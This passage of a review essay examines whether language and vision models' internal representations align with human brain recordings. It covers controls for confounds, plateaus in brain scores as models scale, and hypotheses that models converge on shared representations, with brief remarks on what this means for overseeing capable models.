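Schönmann and colleagues propose counting brain activity before a word as evidence of prediction only if it exceeds what the text's own predictability would produce. Their MEG recordings did not reach that threshold, though they think less noisy ECoG recordings might. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) also concludes that activity before a word in natural listening does not show that the brain activates the word in advance. Neither result rules out prediction, since reading times and brain responses after a word appears still depend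 on how predictable the word was.

### Testing against many controls at once

Two 2026 papers by Xiao Jia compare language models with a much longer list of controls. Both use recordings from electrodes in patients watching films (Brain Treebank) or listening to a podcast (Podcast ECoG), and MEG recordings of people listening to stories (MEG-MASC). The controls include random numbers with the same dimensions as the language model's activations, random numbers that change as slowly as the activations do, and activations shifted in time so that they no longer match the recording. Other controls alter the activations in other ways, for example by shuffling the word order or removing the earlier context.

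*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) introduces L-PACT, a procedure that requires a model to pass four tests. First, the model must predict brain recordings better than both simple features and the strongest control. Second, its pattern of scores across electrodes or sensors must resemble the pattern found between brains. Third, removing one ingredient, such as how surprising each word is, must specifically worsen predictions of the matching brain responses. Fourth, the effect must be reasonably large compared with the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 combinations Jia assessed passed any of the tests, and Jia classifies all of them as explained by the controls.

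Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive raw score. In the other 379, the language model failed to predict the recordings even without controls, so "explained by the controls" wrongly suggests that there was a positive result to explain. Goldstein and colleagues found many electrodes that GPT-2 could predict in what appears to be the same podcast experiment. Jia's analysis therefore mostly fails to reproduce the effect whose cause is in dispute.

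The data were also limited. MEG-MASC supplied 134 of the 146 final combinations, but only one of its recording runs had everything needed for the test of patterns across sensors. The models were small, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters. Jia checked that the procedure can detect a signal. An artificial signal planted in the data passed all four tests, and one brain recording used in place of the model passed the pattern test in Brain Treebank but not in Podcast ECoG. Those signals are much stronger than a language model is likely to produce, so the check doesn't show that L-PACT could detect a weak but real effect.

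L-PACT's test is also statistically hard to pass, because it compares one noisy score with the best of several others. If a language model and nine controls were all equally good, the model would come first only about one time in ten. Some controls, such as shuffled words, also keep much of the language in the text, so losing to one of them would not show that timing explains the score. But the strongest control was often a time-shifted or random one, and a model that loses to random numbers probably isn't predicting much.

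The second paper, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), uses the same three sets of recordings with eight small models and has more positive results. The language model beat both the simple features and the strongest control in 67 of 432 combinations. Of these, 38 came from Brain Treebank, 29 from Podcast ECoG and, again, none from MEG-MASC.

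This is weak evidence that a signal survives controls for timing. The 67 successes are 16% of the total, not far above the 10% that luck might produce, and many of the combinations share the same recordings and models. Slightly less than half of the raw scores (5,541 of 11,232) were positive, about what one would expect from scores scattered around zero, although Jia describes positive predictions as widespread. Averaged by participant, the raw correlations were 0.006 for Brain Treebank, 0.003 for Podcast ECoG and practically zero for MEG-MASC, and none differed reliably from zero. On average, the language models did worse than the strongest control on all three datasets.

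Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis is therefore more informative about confounds than either of these papers. GPT2-XL clearly predicted the Pereira2018 recordings even with whole passages held out, so they could investigate what caused its score.

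## Does brain alignment stop rising as models become more capable?

If better models converge on human representations, brain scores should keep rising as models improve, at least until the scores reach the noise ceiling. Early studies found that larger models scored higher. Most studies since 2025 have found that the rise ends early, both during training and as models grow, and a few have found a decline.

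### The early evidence of growth

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, reported that the language models with the most parameters best predicted fMRI responses to speech. In machine learning, "scaling laws" are smooth curves that relate a model's error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. If brain scores followed such a curve, each larger network would give neuroscientists a better model of the brain, even if they had learned nothing new about brains.

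*Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 language models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied RSA to brain recordings collected by Pereira and colleagues, using the five people who took part in all the experiments and 1,000 randomly chosen voxels from each. In the LLaMA 2 family, the correlation between the model's similarities and the brain's rose from 0.221 at 7 billion parameters to 0.234 at 13 billion and 0.257 at 70 billion. It also rose during the training of another model, Amber, and usually rose when developers fine-tuned a model to follow instructions. Models with higher correlations tended to do better on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model gives the better answer. Ren and colleagues suggested using brain similarity as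 a new way to evaluate models.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in Ren and colleagues' figures, size matters less than the LLaMA 2 series suggests. Mistral-7B scored 0.253 and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 scored 0.254, almost the same as a LLaMA 2 model about nine times as large. RSA compares sentences from the same passage, so closeness in time can inflate its scores too. This inflation doesn't necessarily favour large models, so the trend may be real, but it makes it unclear what larger models were getting better at.

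### Brain scores during training

The Pythia models are useful here because their developers trained every size on the same text and saved copies during training. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the brain alignment of eight sizes at 34 points, from random weights to about 300 billion tokens of training. They used the three datasets from the 2021 language study and two more. In one, Tuckute2024, five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences. The other was a small part of Narratives, covering five people who listened to the same two stories.

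Brain-alignment scores did not change over the first 128 million tokens of training. They then rose steeply and peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. For the rest of training they stayed flat or declined. The pattern was much the same in small and large models.

To find out what the models were learning as their brain scores rose, the team compared those scores with two kinds of ability. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules, such as which verb form goes with which subject. Functional competence is the use of language to reason about the world, which the team measured with questions on science, social situations and common sense. Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. The formal tests predicted a model's brain score at the same point in training significantly better than the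 functional tests did (p < 0.002).

Up to about 2 billion training tokens, brain scores rose as the models got better at predicting the next word. After that, prediction kept improving but brain scores mostly stopped rising. Comparing weak models with stronger ones will therefore show a correlation between prediction and brain alignment, but comparing only strong models may not.

The match with formal competence is fairly weak evidence, because any ability that appears within the first few billion tokens and then stays constant would match the brain scores about as well. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) reports a more specific test. Early language models predicted both hemispheres about equally well, which was odd because the left is dominant for language. In 2024, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that larger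 and better models predict the left hemisphere increasingly better than the right. Their 2026 paper tests which ability appears at the same time as this difference.

One study used ten copies of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, saved at points between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens of training, to predict the average brain responses of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. A difference in how well the model predicted responses in the left and right hemispheres appeared rather suddenly, at around 10 billion tokens. At about the same point, the model began to prefer sentences like "The book that I like is poor" to "The books that I like is poor", and its writing became grammatical. Arithmetic, school science and common-sense reasoning improved at other times.

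The test with other languages is the most convincing part. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English text, so it acquired French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier repeated the analysis with French and Chinese listeners, the left-right difference also appeared later and more slowly. If the two curves had risen together in English by coincidence, we would not expect them to shift together in other languages. This result concerns only the difference between the hemispheres. The total brain score starts rising before formal competence does, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier cite Kauf and colleagues' finding that word meaning contributes more to that score than sentence structure does.

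### Brain scores and model size

At the end of training, the larger Pythia models had no advantage. The average score was lower for the model with 6.9 billion parameters than for the one with 1 billion. This result doesn't depend much on the 128-unit limit that AlKhamissi and colleagues set for every model. With 1,024 or 4,096 units, the scores rose slightly, but the models stayed in much the same order.

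Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, let the regression use all of a layer's activations and still found a plateau. They tested three families of language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average score to three decimal places, on a scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling. The 1.5-billion model scored 0.073 lower than either, a significant difference. The 7-billion model scored 0.028 lower than the 3-billion one (p = 0.06). Recordings of the same people reading the stories showed a similar pattern.

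Nine people aren't enough to establish that two models are exactly equal. The other comparisons in the Qwen2.5 family imply standard errors between about 0.012 and 0.023, so a true difference of 0.03 between the 3-billion and 14-billion models could easily have gone undetected. But the extra 11 billion parameters are unlikely to provide a large benefit.

Oota and colleagues also tested compressed versions of the models. Setting the smallest half of the 3-billion-parameter model's weights to zero lowered its brain score only from 0.924 to 0.907, and most methods of storing the weights less precisely also had little effect. Yet compression made the models worse at tests of grammar, word forms and how sentences connect in a text. Some losses of ability therefore don't show up in brain scores on these recordings, and neither do the gains that come with size.

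The experiment may have limited the larger models by giving them too little text. For each word, the model received at most the 20 words before it, while the listeners might have been following the story for ten minutes. If larger models are better at using long stretches of text, this experiment could not have shown it.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), who varied both model size and context in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*. They compared 22 language models (17 in the conference abstract) with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They first reduced each layer to 50 principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting the models' activations from the brain recordings.

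The researchers were mainly interested in timing. For nine layers of each model, they found the moment after the start of a word at which the brain recording best predicted that layer. In most models, early layers matched early brain activity and deeper layers matched later activity. Their "temporal score" is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match. Among Pythia models, this score rose from 0.44 (not significant) at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion. Ordinary brain alignment also rose with model size.

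Context had a similar effect. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the temporal score was 0.19 when the model received each word alone and 0.93 when it received 1,000 words. Most of the increase came within the first 50 words. This makes the 20-word limit in Oota and colleagues' study seem slightly too short, though context affected ordinary alignment less than it affected timing.

However, Raugel and colleagues also found that both scores, after rising roughly with the logarithm of model size, flattened among the largest models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did little better than the 3-billion model. This agrees with Oota and colleagues' finding that size adds little beyond a few billion parameters. The results for smaller models conflict. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no benefit from size within the Pythia family, while Raugel and colleagues found a clear one in almost the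 same models. Both teams limited the number of features, so that can't explain the difference. But AlKhamissi and colleagues used the models to predict activity in the language network, mostly in fMRI, while Raugel and colleagues predicted the models from MEG sensors all around the head. Nobody has yet worked out which of these differences in method matters.

### Vision models and the fitted curve

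Scale is easier to study in vision, because a university laboratory can afford to train hundreds of image networks from scratch. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, evaluated more than 600 networks that varied in architecture, number of parameters and number of training images, from one per category to the full dataset. They scored each network on Brain-Score's recordings from four monkey visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) and on a behavioural test of whether it confuses the same objects as primates do.

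To summarise the results, they fitted curves of a kind common in machine learning. In the form that Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, later used, the equation is

$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

$S$ is the alignment score, and $X$ is the quantity the researchers increase, which can be the number of parameters, the number of training images or total computation. The term after the minus sign is how far the score is below its limit. $A$ sets the size of this gap, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks. While $X$ is much smaller than $10^{\lambda}$, increasing $X$ hardly changes the sum in the brackets, so the curve starts out flat. Some architectures, such as vision transformers, need the $10^{\lambda}$ term because their scores barely change until they have been trained on a lot of data.

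As $X$ grows without limit, $S$ approaches $E$, so $E$ is the score the curve implies for an infinitely large version of the same training recipe. $E$ can be well below the noise ceiling, which is 1 on these benchmarks.

With $C$ for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, Gokce and Schrimpf obtained

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\left(\frac{C}{10^{13}}\right)^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\left(\frac{C}{10^{13}}\right)^{-0.06}$$

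At $10^{19}$ operations, the curves give a neural score of 0.42 and a behavioural score of 0.39. With a million times as much computation, the neural score rises only to 0.47, while the behavioural score reaches 0.73. Scaling up this training method would therefore make a network's mistakes much more like a primate's without making it much better at predicting the activity of the primate's neurons. Gokce and Schrimpf found the same pattern when they trained networks without labels.

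With an $E$ of 1, the curve for behaviour approaches perfect agreement, but extremely slowly. The remaining distance halves only when computation increases about 100,000-fold, and a score of 0.95 would take something like $10^{37}$ operations, which is far out of reach. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. It is safer to conclude that behavioural alignment was still rising in the largest networks, while neural alignment had nearly stopped.

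The limit $E$ also depends on what researchers increase. Adding parameters alone gave a limit of 0.44. Adding training images gave 0.46 with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 0.48 with EcoSet, whose categories better reflect the objects that matter to people. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, with ten times the compute, researchers would get the best overall neural and behavioural alignment by using about five times as many images and only twice as many parameters. The gains were largest in IT and smallest in V1, where alignment levels off after little training.

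The 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues extended this to eight datasets, with electrode recordings from monkeys and fMRI, EEG and MEG recordings from people. (EEG measures electrical activity through the scalp.) Scores levelled off in every type of recording, although at different values. The fitted curves also held for large networks that the researchers had left out of the fit, including some trained on images with captions. Architecture mattered a lot when networks had seen few images. At that stage, CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system, scored well above vision transformers, but the gap closed with more training, and the transformers could overtake it.

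They then held the networks fixed and varied the amount of brain data used to fit the regression. This had the largest effect of anything they tried. Each doubling of the number of images raised scores by about the same amount. The fitted limit was 1, the noise ceiling, for four of the six datasets in this analysis. For the other two it was about 0.8 and just over 0.9.

Some of those limits are far above the measured scores. With all the available images, an ordinary linear regression reached only 0.46 on one of the fMRI datasets and 0.25 on one of the EEG datasets, so a fitted limit of 1 is a guess about values far outside the measured range. The upward slope within that range is well supported, though. Shen and colleagues (2025) argue for convergent evolution between brains and AI, and Gokce and colleagues also cite their paper among the studies in which alignment improves with scale but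 levels off at a point that depends on the benchmark.

### Evidence of decline

Brain alignment could plateau even if models keep their human-like features and add others. A decline would count more against the convergence hypothesis, because it might mean that better models are replacing those features.

Linsley and colleagues argued in 2023 that image networks were becoming worse models of IT as they classified photographs more accurately. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks under controlled conditions, compared them with four visual areas, and found a plateau rather than a decline. Their study is better suited to isolating the effect of scale, but it can't rule out that something else about the best modern networks, such as how developers train them, lowers their scores. In language, Caucheteux and King's best word predictors scored below some weaker ones, and the larger Pythia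 models scored below the 1-billion-parameter one.

The clearest decline is in how well models predict human behaviour. People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it, and a language model's probabilities can predict these delays. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word. Oh and Schuler found that surprisal from larger models fits human reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones.

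Word frequency offers an explanation. A large model is trained on so much text that it predicts rare words well, including many that surprise a human reader. Suppose a reader would give "clarinet" a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the next word in a story, a surprisal of about 10 bits. A small model might assign it about the same probability. A large model that uses a clue from three sentences earlier might assign it 1 in 30, or about 5 bits. The reader still slows down at the word, but the large model's surprisal is too low to account for the delay.

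AlKhamissi and colleagues compared brain scores with a behavioural score based on the reading times of 180 people. The two scores rose together early in training, but the relation later disappeared, and in larger models it turned negative. They conclude that models that surpass people at predicting words come to rely on different mechanisms from those people use to understand language.

The reading times don't support a conclusion that strong. If the frequency explanation is right, the large model may have the same concept of a clarinet as the reader and differ only in how strongly it predicts the word. That difference in expectations is real, but it doesn't show that the model's concepts have different boundaries from people's.

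### Why the scores level off

Noisy recordings are the simplest explanation for a plateau, since a model that has reached the noise ceiling has no room to improve. Oota and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 0.924 of the ceiling, so a perfect model could have beaten it by only 0.076 of the ceiling. Because the ceiling is uncertain, this dataset could hardly distinguish a 14-billion-parameter model from a much better one.

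Other recordings leave far more room for scores to rise. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked their results on SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its average score rose only from 0.50 to 0.54 between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens. That average combines five datasets that look very different from each other.

| Dataset | Estimated ceiling (raw correlation) | Normalised score after 250 billion tokens | Normalised score after 4 trillion tokens |
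|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 0.086 and 0.144 (two experiments) | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.222 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.559 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Blank2014 | 0.178 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Narratives | 0.181 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

SmolLM2 is at the ceiling on Pereira2018, the most widely used of these datasets, so a better model could not score meaningfully higher there. On Narratives it predicts almost nothing. Tuckute2024 is the most informative, because its recordings are by far the most reliable and the model is still well short of the ceiling. It also shows the largest increase, although that may be luck, since no earlier copy of the model scored above 0.57. In vision, the fitted limit of 0.48 is less than half the ceiling. Noise in the test recordings therefore explains the plateau on some datasets but clearly not on others.

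Dividing by the ceiling corrects for noise in the test data but not in the data used to fit the regression. If those recordings are few or noisy, the fitted weights will be poor, and even a model with all the right features will score well below 1. Gokce and colleagues' results make this a strong explanation for why vision scores are low, but it is less certain that it also explains why they stop rising. More brain data could raise every network's score by the same amount, which would only raise the plateau. Or it could help large networks most, if they carry the relevant information along weaker directions that a regression needs more data to find, as Canatar and colleagues' theory allows. Plotting score against network size for several amounts of brain data would distinguish these possibilities.

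In language, one result counts against the explanation that alignment levels off because of a shortage of data. Raugel and colleagues had recordings for about 270,000 words and only needed to fit weights for the MEG sensors, so overfitting should not have been a serious problem. The 70-billion-parameter model still did little better than the 3-billion-parameter one. However, they report raw correlations, so it is hard to say how close both models were to the limit set by noise.

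Using the same number of features for every model might itself create a plateau. A large model could spread its knowledge of language over thousands of units, so 128 of them would capture a smaller share of it. AlKhamissi and colleagues' check with 4,096 units makes this unlikely for Pythia, and Oota and colleagues found a plateau without limiting the number of features. The opposite concern, that some of the rise in alignment in early regression studies came from larger models' extra activations, seems better founded.

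AlKhamissi and colleagues prefer a different explanation. The recordings cover the language network, which hardly responds to arithmetic or general reasoning. Once a model has learned the rules of the language, further progress in reasoning therefore does not raise its score. The close match between grammar and the left-right difference in OLMo-2 fits this explanation well.

But the plateau also appears outside the language network. Oota and colleagues found it across the whole cortex, including areas that respond to the broader meaning of a story, and Raugel and colleagues found it with sensors around the whole head. A broader version of the explanation, that the limit comes from what people were doing in the scanner, still fits these results. Someone listening to an anecdote on the radio isn't proving theorems or planning a software project. A model with 3 billion parameters may already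 represent most of what the listener's brain does with the story, in which case a larger model's extra abilities wouldn't improve predictions of brain activity.

AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that other regions need testing, but say that existing data are mostly unsuitable. The texts in the public datasets don't reliably engage the networks that people use for hard reasoning, so different people's recordings from those regions have little in common. Most experiments that do engage these networks report only one average response to a block of hard problems and another to a block of easy ones, but an encoding model needs a separate response to each problem. The team expects scores for the reasoning network to follow functional competence, but this remains a prediction until someone makes such recordings.

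The remaining possibility is that capable models really diverge from people. The reading times and the declining scores of larger Pythia models fit this explanation. In vision, though, networks' mistakes became more like those of primates while their neural scores stayed flat, which is hard to reconcile with a general drift away from human vision. Fine-tuning on brain recordings also slightly raises the scores of networks that have plateaued, so they can learn at least some of the missing information.

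The flat scores are weak evidence for or against convergence, because distinctions found only in the model barely affect a regression from model to brain. Raugel and colleagues' reversed regression, from brain to model, is more sensitive to these distinctions, but only if they show up in the 50 directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A small, unusual concept that might matter in deciding whether a hard case counts as "deceptive" would probably not show up there.

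No single explanation covers all of these plateaus. On Pereira2018 and the *Moth Radio Hour* recordings, the models are so close to the ceiling that noise is enough to explain the plateau. For the image networks, the shortage of brain data and the limits of training on labelled photographs probably both contribute. For language models in general, I expect the main cause is the easy listening and reading tasks, which hardly require the abilities that keep improving after the first few billion tokens.

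### How far the tests are from the best models

The people who most want to know whether convergence continues are worried about models much more capable than the ones in these studies. AlKhamissi and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters, and Oota and colleagues at 14 billion. Ren and colleagues and Raugel and colleagues each went up to 70 billion, and their largest models date from 2024. By late 2026, developers had released the weights of models with a trillion parameters, about 14 times as many. The strongest models by then could solve famous open problems in mathematics and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is far beyond what any model in these studies can do.

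Newer models differ from older ones in more than size. They also learn from more data and practise solving problems by trial and error. We can't tell from a curve fitted to the older models how that kind of training affects a brain score.

Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. Ren and colleagues note that they could not test closed models such as ChatGPT because the method needs a model's internal activations, which the companies don't publish. The companies could run the existing benchmarks on their own models without scanning anyone, since most of the brain recordings are public. But a flat result on *Moth Radio Hour* stories would be weak evidence about concepts that a model uses only in work too difficult for the people scanned.

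## When models agree with each other, do they also agree with brains?

Brain scores mostly stop rising once language models reach a few billion parameters, but the models may still be becoming more similar to one another. Some researchers think all capable models are approaching the same representation of the world. If human brains share that representation, agreement between models would be indirect evidence that the models have human concepts.

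### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and according to the hypothesis, a good enough learner recovers the reality behind them.

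To compare two models, Huh and colleagues look at which inputs each model treats as similar. For every input, they find the $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and count how many neighbours the models have in common:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in model A, and $n$ is the number of inputs. Identical neighbours give a score of 1. Two unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. The measure can also compare a vision model with a language model, if the first receives pictures and the second their captions. A photograph of a clarinet might have photographs of an oboe and a violin among its neighbours in the vision model. The score is higher if the captions of those two photographs are also neighbours of the clarinet's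 caption in the language model.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another, while the weak models differed in many ways. Better language models also agreed more with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The scores reached only 0.16, which is probably far above chance but means about five in six neighbours differed between the two models. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

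They give several reasons to expect convergence. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also derive a possible end point for one family of learners, which are trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The best such learner represents observations $a$ and $b$ so that their similarity equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

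$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This is positive if $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Two captions then occur together as often as the two matching pictures, so a learner that sees only captions and one that sees only pictures arrive at the same similarities.

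Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph can convey. They found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, which is consistent with missing information limiting convergence. This limitation is a problem for supervising models, because "deceptive", like freedom of speech, is an abstract concept that is hard to show in a picture.

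*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects on philosophical grounds that the underlying reality in this account is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the derivation does specify an end point, the similarities $K$. The more serious question is whether real models are approaching any common end point.

### How much of the agreement is real?

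Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One of these is CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. For two unrelated sets of random activations with $d$ dimensions each and $n$ inputs, the simplest version of CKA comes to roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions. Two wide models can therefore look similar just because they are wide. (This may also help explain why CKA hardly distinguished real text from random tokens in AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests.)

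A second problem is that deeper models have many more chances of matching by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that the clarinet in one model is paired with a hurricane in the other. They do this many times to see what scores arise by chance. They set real scores below the chance threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that perfect similarity is still 1. If a study reports the best pair of layers, they also take the best pair in every shuffled comparison.

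After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had already reported only a very weak trend when they used CKA, one such measure. Vision and language models still agreed about nearest neighbours, but not about the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other.

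The weaker hypothesis may not be enough for human oversight, because many human concepts group things that are not near neighbours. A poisonous mushroom, an icy road and a forged email are all dangerous, but their closest neighbours are probably other mushrooms, roads and emails. Two models could match on all of those neighbours and still differ in whether they group the three together.

### Why models might agree with each other and not with people

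Models have more in common with one another than with people. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text and photographs, with similar objectives and a handful of architectures. Networks that learned from the same photographs could agree with each other and still be wrong, for instance if they all mistook a cow on sand for a camel.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the culture of the field could also produce agreement. Developers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Models might then become human-like because people made them so, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. That would help overseers as long as developers keep doing it, but it would give them no assurance about models built or trained in other ways.

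Huh and colleagues extend their argument to brains only briefly, suggesting that brains and networks face the same problem of finding structure in images, text and sounds. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction from this. If brains share the representation that models are converging on, then whatever makes models converge, such as scale and competence, should also raise brain alignment. The plateau in brain scores is weak evidence against this prediction.

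Researchers can also study agreement between people without using a model as the standard. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovers a space common to different people directly from their brain recordings. A shared human space would give models something definite to converge on, but it wouldn't show that they do.

### Dimensions that networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, measured both kinds of agreement for the same features. They used 872 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a very large fMRI study, had seen. They split each network layer's activations into principal components, which they call dimensions. For every dimension they then asked two questions:

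- How well can other networks predict it? The median correlation across the other networks is its "universality".
- How well can a person's visual cortex predict it? The mean correlation across the eight people is its "brain similarity".

Both regressions predict the network's features, so this method detects features that the brain recordings lack. The researchers repeated the analysis for four groups of networks. The table's last two columns give the correlation between universality and brain similarity, before and after controlling for how much of the layer's variance each dimension carries, measured by rank.

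| Networks | What differs between them | Dimensions | Correlation | Controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trained ResNet-18 | Random starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 image classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 trained ResNet-50 | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18 | Random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored close to zero on both universality and brain similarity. A small minority in the trained networks scored high on both, and hardly any had high brain similarity but low universality. So what the networks shared with the brain did not depend much on their architecture or training task. The smaller correlations in the last column are more reliable, because networks tend to share high-variance dimensions.

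Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its most universal dimensions and used RSA to compare it with the brain again. With only ten dimensions, or even five, the trained networks' scores did not fall, and on average they rose slightly, so the thousands of other dimensions had contributed almost nothing to them.

The shared dimensions seem to reflect meaning. In the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports. Similarities between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with similarities between their captions, as measured by a language model. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was zero.

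The untrained networks had the strongest correlation between universality and brain similarity, but even their most widely shared dimensions had fairly low brain similarity. These dimensions mostly reflected simple properties such as broad gradients of brightness. Chen and Bonner point out that if a group of networks were trained to count the red pixels in an image, the count would be universal within that group but have little to do with the brain. Universality depends on which networks are compared, and Chen and Bonner's were conventional vision networks trained on natural images.

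*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar relation when whole models are compared. Among 162 vision models, those with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from macaque IT cortex (r = 0.74) and human judgements (r = 0.76). This supports Chen and Bonner's finding with a different species and a behavioural measure. The doubt about red pixels remains, because a correlation across existing models can't show what a very different kind of model would learn.

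A short LessWrong post, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, describes Chen and Bonner's study as among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that very different learners will find the same abstractions because the world itself favours them. The study supports a modest version of this for vision. But "food" and "sports" are broad subject areas, and Chen and Bonner did not check where a network draws the boundary of either.

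### What about the features they don't share?

Some researchers, including Bonner, make a stronger claim. According to the "universal representation hypothesis", humans share the features that networks have in common but not the features peculiar to individual networks. If so, ranking networks by brain score has little point, because the differences between them have nothing to do with the brain. The hypothesis was the subject of a public debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025).

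Eghbal Hosseini, another proponent, had tested the idea with colleagues in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024). They sorted stimuli instead of features. They searched for sentences and images that a group of high-performing networks represented similarly, and others that the networks represented differently, then compared how well the networks predicted brain responses to each set. The networks better predicted responses to the stimuli they agreed on. This would be expected if the networks agree because they have converged on the brain's representation. But sentences that networks agree on also differ in other ways from sentences they don't, so something other than agreement may make the responses easier to predict.

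*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It scores each image by how consistently a group of networks represents it, and separately by how consistently human brains do, using brain responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The two sets of scores had little correlation, even in the high-level visual regions whose function is most like a network's. The two studies' findings can both be true, because networks could predict brains best on images where the networks agree, while brains also agree with one another on many images that the networks represent differently.

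People seem to share more than the ten dimensions that were enough for RSA. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, which also studied responses to natural scenes, found shared structure across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions. Most of these dimensions carry little variance, and the few that carry a lot dominate RSA. A network can therefore match the brain well under RSA without being tested on most of the dimensions people share.

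The regressions are especially likely to miss rare concepts. A feature present in half of all photographs has a variance of 0.25, while one present in 1% has a variance of about 0.01. Only about nine of the 872 photographs would contain the rarer feature, and it would probably be spread across several weak dimensions, so the regressions could easily miss it even if people and networks share it. Chen and Bonner suggest that dividing up the activations differently, such as into sparse features that are usually zero, might reveal more agreement. Their results so far provide very little evidence about whether networks share the rare distinctions that a safety monitor would need.

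### Equal scores and the NeuroAI Turing Test

If different networks share most of their brain-like properties, they should get similar brain scores, and they often do. Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that networks with very different architectures could reach similar scores, and that the variety of images in a network's training data affected its score most consistently. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that similar scores are particularly common when the mapping from model to brain is flexible, such as a fitted regression.

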